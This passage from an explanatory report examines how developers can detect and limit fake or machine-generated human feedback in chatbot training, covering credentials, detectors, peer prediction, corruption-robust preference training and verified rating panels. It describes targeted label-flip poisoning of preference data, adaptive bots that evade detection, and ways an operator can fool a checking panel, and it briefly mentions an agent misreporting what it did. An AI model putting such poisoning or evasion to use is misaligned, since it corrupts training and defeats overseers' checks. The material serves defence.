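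Adler and colleagues suggest accepting several kinds of credential and keeping basic services open to people who have none. A developer could follow this advice by letting everyone use the chatbot and asking for a credential only from those who want their ratings to count.

Counting only ratings from users with a credential would keep the chatbot open to everyone, but users without one would have no influence on it. The developer would also misjudge what its users want. Suppose 10% of users have a credential, and 60% of them prefer short answers, compared with 40% of the other users. Only 42% of all users would prefer short answers, but the developer would conclude from the verified ratings that most do.

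### Who checks the issuer?

An issuer decides who counts as a person. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, and a company could favour the websites that pay it. An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. Zero-knowledge proofs would make this hard for a developer to notice, because a vote from an invented person looks the same as one from a real person.

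Sam Altman co-founded both OpenAI and the company behind World ID, which would create a conflict of interest if OpenAI used World ID to decide whose ratings counted. Several people who wrote *Personhood credentials*, including two of its lead authors, worked at OpenAI. The paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system.

Adler and colleagues recommend audits, public code and a choice of issuers. Some of the people Ide and Sharma interviewed also asked for government supervision. Having several issuers weakens each one's power over users, but it also gives each person more votes. A developer that accepts all the issuers depends on the least careful one. A single dishonest issuer could invent enough people to outvote everyone the others had checked.

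A developer can limit this damage by recording which issuer vouched for each rating. If ratings from one issuer suddenly multiply, or differ sharply from the rest, the developer can set them aside while it investigates. Recording the issuer reveals a little more about each user, especially if the issuer has few customers.

### What happens when someone steals a credential?

Stealing a person's identity can cost less than renting it, because the thief pays the victim nothing. The thief might vote only on websites the victim never visits, so the victim may not notice.

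The system's privacy also makes a stolen credential difficult to cancel. If the issuer kept no record of which key belongs to Ana, it doesn't know which one to remove from its list. If it gives her a new credential without cancelling the old one, she has two, or she and the thief have one each. An issuer that replaces credentials too easily would let dishonest people collect them by falsely reporting losses.

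Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, encrypted records for recovery, and credentials that expire quickly. If credentials expired after 30 days, one stolen at a random moment would work for another 15 days on average, but every honest user would have to renew about 12 times a year. World says the 2026 version of World ID lets users recover their account and replace its keys.

Some of Ide and Sharma's participants proposed credentials that expire and regular biometric checks, so that only the rightful owner could use a credential. The checks would make stolen or rented credentials harder to use, but they would also require people who were already uneasy about one scan to accept repeated scans.

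## How can unverified feedback be checked and corrected?

Many products will never ask users for a credential, and a user who has one can still paste in a chatbot's opinion. A developer can examine the feedback itself instead of verifying who submitted it.

### Text, timing and behaviour

Written answers give a detector more evidence than other kinds of feedback. Veselovsky and colleagues tested their 2023 classifier against a record, which it had not used, of which crowdworkers had copied text. The classifier attributed 55% of summaries to AI when the worker had copied something, and 9% when the worker had not. It was evidently detecting real AI use, but neither figure is an error rate, because some people copy text for innocent reasons and others retype a chatbot's answer. Blocking copy-paste reduces AI use but also removes this evidence.

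Detectors now have to identify output from better models. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which detectors did much worse on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects, and text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify. Pew's web-page detector and Prolific's check for survey agents made few errors in tests, but neither was tested against an opponent who could try the detector first and adjust to evade it.

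*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with bots that adapt to detection. Eighty bots promoted political messages on a test social network. Their training had penalised them whenever a detector suspended an account, so they had learned to vary their behaviour. Participants reported accounts they suspected, and their F1 score, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of accusations that were right, was about 0.45 out of 1. Combining their reports with AI detectors' predictions worked better than either alone. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, so some may have been careless or not human.

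Even a good detector's flags are often wrong when machine-written answers are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If machines write 10% of the answers, 36% of the flagged answers are human. If machines write 1%, that share rises to 86%. False flags can cause workers' submissions to be rejected. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 had rejected submissions.

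The same detector is better at estimating the machine share than at identifying culprits, because known error rates can be subtracted:

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written answers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 10% of answers are machine-written, it flags 12.5% of all answers, and the formula gives the correct share of (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%. When the detector is out of date, the formula gives a wrong estimate with no sign of error. If the machine-written answers come from a new model and the detector catches only half of them, it flags 9.5% of all answers, and a developer who still assumes 80% detection gets an estimate of 6%.

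*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) also judges whole collections of text. It measures variety of vocabulary, rare phrases, and how much the text's predictability varies across several small models. Setting the alarm threshold in the obvious way produced about four times as many false alarms as intended. Calibrating it on separate clean text corrected this. The tests were small, covered only English, and assumed that nobody was trying to evade detection.

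### What a single click reveals

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually gives less evidence of whether it came from a person or a machine than a hundred-word summary does, because each word choice in the summary may shift the odds slightly. Suppose people give a thumbs-up to 70% of the answers they rate, machines give one to 80%, and machines supply 10% of ratings. A thumbs-up then raises the probability that a machine gave the rating from 10% to 11.3%, and a thumbs-down lowers it to 6.9%.

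A hundred ratings from one account would be more revealing. If a machine gave them, they would typically raise the estimated probability that the account is run by a machine to about 59%. But an operator can spread the ratings over a hundred accounts, or have the machines press thumbs-up 70% of the time. Timing and mouse movement add some evidence, though Westwood's survey agent could already imitate both.

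Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that multiple-choice answers lack the features that text detectors need. They develop an alternative that compares raters with one another.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores raters by how their answers relate to other raters' answers when nobody knows the truth. One simple rule takes how often two raters agree on the same item and subtracts how often their answers match on different items:

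$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same item}) - P(\text{agree on different items})$$

If half the correct answers to a set of yes/no questions are yes, two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Their answers to different items match 50% of the time, and subtracting that from their agreement gives a score of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Two raters who always say yes agree on every item, but their answers to different items also always match, so they score 0. The subtraction matters most when one answer is common. If only 5% of comments are toxic, someone who always answers "not toxic" without reading would otherwise look like an excellent rater.

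If two copies of one model agree on 95% of items, they score 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 under the rule, two and a half times as much as the people. They would get the same score even if the model were usually wrong.

A few copies of the model in a large crowd of raters do little harm. If the model is right 70% of the time, a copy agrees with a person on 62% of items and scores 0.12 with that person, while two people score 0.18 with each other. When copies are rare, they are paired mostly with people, so they rank lowest. Once they exceed about 15% of raters, they are paired with each other often enough to outscore everyone else.

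### Taking the model's answer into account

Zhang and colleagues' repair requires the developer to ask a model the same questions, sort the items by the model's answers, and apply the rule separately within each group. When the model said yes, raters who copy it also say yes almost every time. Copiers therefore match each other nearly as often on different items as on the same one, so the subtraction removes almost all of their score. Raters who answer for themselves keep more of their score because they sometimes agree with each other against the model.

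The table shows the effect in a simple case. The model has a usual answer to each question, and 80% of these answers are right. It randomly gives a different answer just often enough that two copies of the model agree on 95% of questions.

| Pair of raters | Original score | Score within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.18 | 0.122 |
| A person and a copier | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| Two copiers | 0.45 | 0.045 |
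| Two raters who always say yes | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on existing human ratings, including 10,461 comparisons of language model answers, the kind of data that trains reward models. They replaced up to 20% of the raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4. They also added some who answered at random and some who nearly always gave the most common answer. They measured how often the method scored a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheater, which would happen 50% of the time if the scores were random.

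On the comparisons, the repaired rule succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the original. The gap was wider in the worst tenth of trials, where the repaired rule succeeded at most 77% of the time and the original at most 43%, which means the original rule was flagging honest people as cheats. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the repair added only one or two percentage points. The developer often needed the model's answers to only half of the questions.

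An 85% success rate is too low to justify punishing individuals, and some of the original raters may have been cheating. The cheaters also used simple strategies. The strongest guarantee holds only if, once the developer knows one answer from the model, its further answers are nearly independent of each other and of the truth. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition usually failed. Their weaker guarantee covers people who copy the model on some items and answer honestly on others, but not someone who thinks about every item and then says yes whenever either they or the model would.

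The developer also has to guess which model the cheaters use. Grouping by a different model's answers often left much of the copiers' agreement in place, and the rule still rewarded it. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying every likely model and keeping each rater's lowest score. The strongest of the five models they tested was GPT-4. As models agree with people more often, raters will have fewer shared disagreements with the model to earn points from. If the model becomes more accurate than the raters, the rule may reward the raters' shared mistakes.

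Scoring people by how often they agree with others can penalize honest people with unusual tastes, because their scores look like those of people clicking at random.

The main obstacle in a live product is that users rate answers to their own prompts, so no two users rate the same answer. A developer would have to show some answers to several people, which is normal in paid annotation but not with a thumbs-up button.

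### Training on corrupted preferences

A developer who cannot find the false votes can try to limit their influence on training. How well this works depends largely on who chose which votes to corrupt.

Random errors are easy to correct for if their rate is known. Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time, but 20% of votes are reversed at random. A's recorded share falls to 65%. A developer who knows the reversal rate can recover the true share, since (0.65 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.75, but needs about 3.4 times as many votes to reach the same precision. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a correction for random reversals into DPO, a training method that needs no reward model. The corrected version did better than standard DPO in tests that included a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Such corrections can work at any known reversal rate below one half, the rate at which votes contain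 no information.

An operator who can choose which 20% of votes to reverse can concentrate the reversals on one subject. If 30% of the comparisons concern medicine, the operator can reverse two thirds of those votes and no others. A's share on medical questions then falls to 42%, so the model learns the opposite of what people want on those questions. The correction for random errors would make this worse by lowering the 42% to 36%, and it would also inflate A's correct 75% share on other subjects to 92%.

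Several methods do not assume that errors are random. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds an error term to each comparison and penalises the total, which keeps most of the terms at zero. This caps how far one vote can move the scores. For example, if an answer has a 73% chance of winning, a vote against it would normally move the scores in proportion to 0.73, but a cap of 0.5 reduces this to 0.5. A vote for the answer keeps its full effect because its value, 0.27, is below the cap.

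Bukharin and colleagues prove that this method recovers the true rewards as data accumulate, but only if the number of corrupted votes grows more slowly than the total. That condition would hold if bad votes rose from a hundred in 10,000 to a thousand in a million, but not if the machine share stayed at 10%.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can see all the data and then alter a fixed fraction ε of it, including answers as well as votes. In the simplest version of the method, the developer repeatedly selects the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that the reward model fits best and retrains the model on only those. Some loss remains however much data is collected, and its size depends on ε and on how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. With even coverage, the proven upper limit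 on the loss is roughly proportional to ε. With patchier coverage, it scales with the square root or even the fourth root of ε. Reducing the corrupted share from 16% to 1% would therefore cut the limit to a sixteenth, a quarter or only a half of its original value, respectively. The proofs assume that rewards are linear in known features, so they do not establish a safe share of machine-generated feedback for a chatbot.

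The newest of these methods, from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), calculates how far training would shift if someone had reversed a given vote. In the simplified models the paper analyses, the shift depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one won, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which votes are false. The method then discards the K comparisons that could do the most damage, where K must be at least the number of reversed votes.

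Yang and colleagues reversed 48,000 of 160,000 training votes and measured the resulting model's distance from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had reversed the most damaging votes, discarding some comparisons cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to a best case, because the defence discarded exactly the kind of comparison the attacker had chosen. Against an attack designed to steer the model towards a particular target, discarding comparisons and penalising large changes gave a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues call the 30% reversal rate a severe stress test and do not present it as an estimate of real attacks. When fewer votes are false, losing good data can harm the model more than the attack does.

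### When half the feedback is false

If half the raters consistently favour short answers, the other half favour long ones, and one group consists of bots, no analysis of the ratings can show which group it is. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, explain that this symmetry makes it impossible to guarantee a single correct answer when no more than half the data are real.

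Research shows that an algorithm can use unverified feedback to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. A small sample of verified feedback, collected under conditions that establish it is human, can then be used to pick that answer. The number of verified examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) apply the idea to groups in which the unreliable raters may all be colluding. Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one large cluster. If at least 40% of raters are reliable, at most two separate clusters can be that large, and the developer can rate a few items personally to see which cluster to believe. The method requires reliable raters to make independent errors and broadly share the developer's ranking.

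Each rater's workload does not grow with the size of the crowd, but it can be enormous. If 40% of raters are reliable and the developer wants the best tenth of items to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem's formula, without its unknown constant, gives about 1.6 million ratings per rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say this requirement is probably higher than necessary. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) describes finding the best way to combine a small amount of trusted data with a large amount of untrusted data as difficult, and cites recent work that posed the best achievable accuracy as an open question.

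### Correcting a large pool with a few verified ratings

The problem becomes much easier if verified people rate a random selection of the same items as the pool. The developer can then measure the pool's error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the calculation for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements, and unverified ratings can take the place of the predictions:

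$$\text{estimate} = \text{pool mean} + \text{average of (verified} - \text{pool) on shared items}$$

Suppose a model's 10,000 answers each have one unverified yes/no rating, and 70% are rated helpful. Verified people then rate 400 randomly chosen answers and find 55% helpful, compared with 68% in the unverified ratings of the same answers. The unverified ratings are therefore 13 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate for all the answers is 70% − 13% = 57%. This is slightly higher than the verified people's 55% because the lower unverified rating of the sample (68% rather than 70%) suggests that those 400 answers were a little worse than average.

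The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{gap}}^2}{n} + \frac{s_{\text{pool}}^2}{N}}$$

Here n is the number of shared items, N is the size of the pool, and the two s terms are the standard deviations of the gaps and of the pool's ratings. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4, meaning the pool and the verified people disagree on about 18% of items, the result is about 0.02.

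| Source | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool alone | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.69–0.71 |
| 400 verified ratings alone | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.50–0.60 |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.53–0.61 |

The pool alone gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. Combining the pool with the 400 verified ratings is as good as having about 590 verified ratings. This is a modest gain for 10,000 extra ratings, and it would be larger if the pool's ratings matched people's more often.

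The calculation works whether the pool's error comes from bots, bored crowdworkers or polite users, and it removes shared bias that more ratings from the same pool would not. But a bad pool can make the estimate less precise. If the pool clicked yes at random 70% of the time, the standard error would rise to 0.034, which is worse than ignoring the pool. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the pool an adjustable weight, which falls towards zero when its ratings are useless. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate right on average, so it affects only precision. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.7 and reduces the standard error to 0.019.

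Measuring how a machine judge's scores differ from people's is safer than assuming a difference. Developers often suspect machine judges of favouring long answers and correct for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this correction on a set of summaries for which people also gave higher scores to longer ones, and recovery of the best summaries fell from 52% to 43%.

Correcting for the average gap does not fix individual ratings. The pool could overrate medical answers by 0.3 and underrate recipes by 0.3, and the overall gap would be zero if the two were equally common. Measuring the gap by topic requires more verified ratings, since 400 ratings spread over 20 topics leave 20 for each, with a standard error of about 0.09.

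Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to logistic regression, which includes the Bradley-Terry model when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features. A developer could therefore correct a simple reward model the same way, but their guarantee does not cover training a whole neural network.

### A verified panel that stays out of training

A developer could turn the comparison into a routine:

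1. Recruit a panel of verified people and keep their ratings out of training.
2. After each update, wait until the pool has rated the new model's answers, then draw some of those answers at random for the panel to rate.
3. Calculate the average gap and its standard error, overall and for important topics.
4. Spend extra panel time on topics where the panel and the pool disagree.
5. If the gap passes a limit chosen in advance, stop training on the pool's new feedback or give it less weight until somebody finds the cause.

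Nobody in the work described here has tested the whole routine on a deployed model, although each calculation in it is standard.

The panel's ratings have to stay out of training because the correction assumes that the pool's ratings do not depend on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same condition. If the developer trains an AI rater on the panel's verdicts and then compares the two on the same items, the gap will look smaller than it is on other items. Choosing among updates can also make the gap look too small. If a developer tries 20 ways of reweighting the pool and keeps the one closest to the panel, the match is partly due to chance, so the developer should confirm the choice on new items.

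Some developers will have too few verified ratings to reserve them all for checking. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to use one small set both to train a predictor and to correct it. The developer divides the set into parts and uses each part to check a predictor trained on the others. This gives more precise results than permanently setting one part aside, but it leaves the developer without a panel that is entirely independent of training.

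If the panel spends extra time on disputed topics, the developer has to weight each topic by its share of the pool to get the right overall gap. Suppose the gap is −0.60 on a disputed tenth of items and −0.08 on the rest, for an overall gap of −0.13. If the panel spends half its time on the disputed tenth, an unweighted average gives −0.34 instead.

The limit in step 5 has to allow for noise. With 400 shared items per update, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 0.028, so changes smaller than about 0.06 are hard to distinguish from chance. If an alarm goes off by chance in 5% of weekly checks, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is about 93%. Raising the limit to three standard errors lowers this to about 13%, but the panel would miss more small changes.

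Comparing each gap only with the previous one would miss a slow decline in the pool. If the gap widens by 0.01 with every update, no single step looks unusual, but after 20 updates the gap has widened by 0.2. The developer should therefore also compare each new gap with the one measured at the start.

The number of verified ratings needed depends on how often the model changes. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so checking each version with 400 ratings would take nearly 2,000 verified ratings a day. A company that releases this often might check several versions together and accept that any warning would come later.

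After the alarm goes off, adding verified ratings to the training mix may not be enough, since Wei and Zhang showed that real data do not restore the guarantee when the other raters' preferences conflict with people's. Reducing the pool's weight directly reduces the influence of the conflicting ratings.

### What would defeat the panel

The obvious weakness is that the panel may be no more reliable than the pool. If 30% of its members copy the model that produces the pool's ratings, a true gap of 0.13 appears as 0.09. Supervised sessions would make copying harder, but they cost more and attract fewer people.

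A panel of honest people may still disagree with the users, because panel members are reading other people's conversations and may not realise that a user wanted a one-word answer or had already tried the suggested fix. Their tastes may differ too. When the panel and the users disagree, the developer therefore has to look at the disputed answers to find out whether bots are responsible.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If an agent failed to do what it reported and the panel cannot see this, the panel will approve the failure just as the pool does, and the gap between the two will be zero. People who have adopted the model's opinions would produce the same reassuring result.

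An operator who can recognise the shared items can vote honestly on those and dishonestly on the rest. Choosing the shared items only after the pool has voted on them prevents this, as long as nobody can change a vote afterwards.

Random checks also miss narrow attacks. If an operator corrupts the ratings on one item in a thousand, a panel that rates 400 items has a 67% chance of seeing none of them. The panel would need to rate about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a single disputed rating would not look like an attack.
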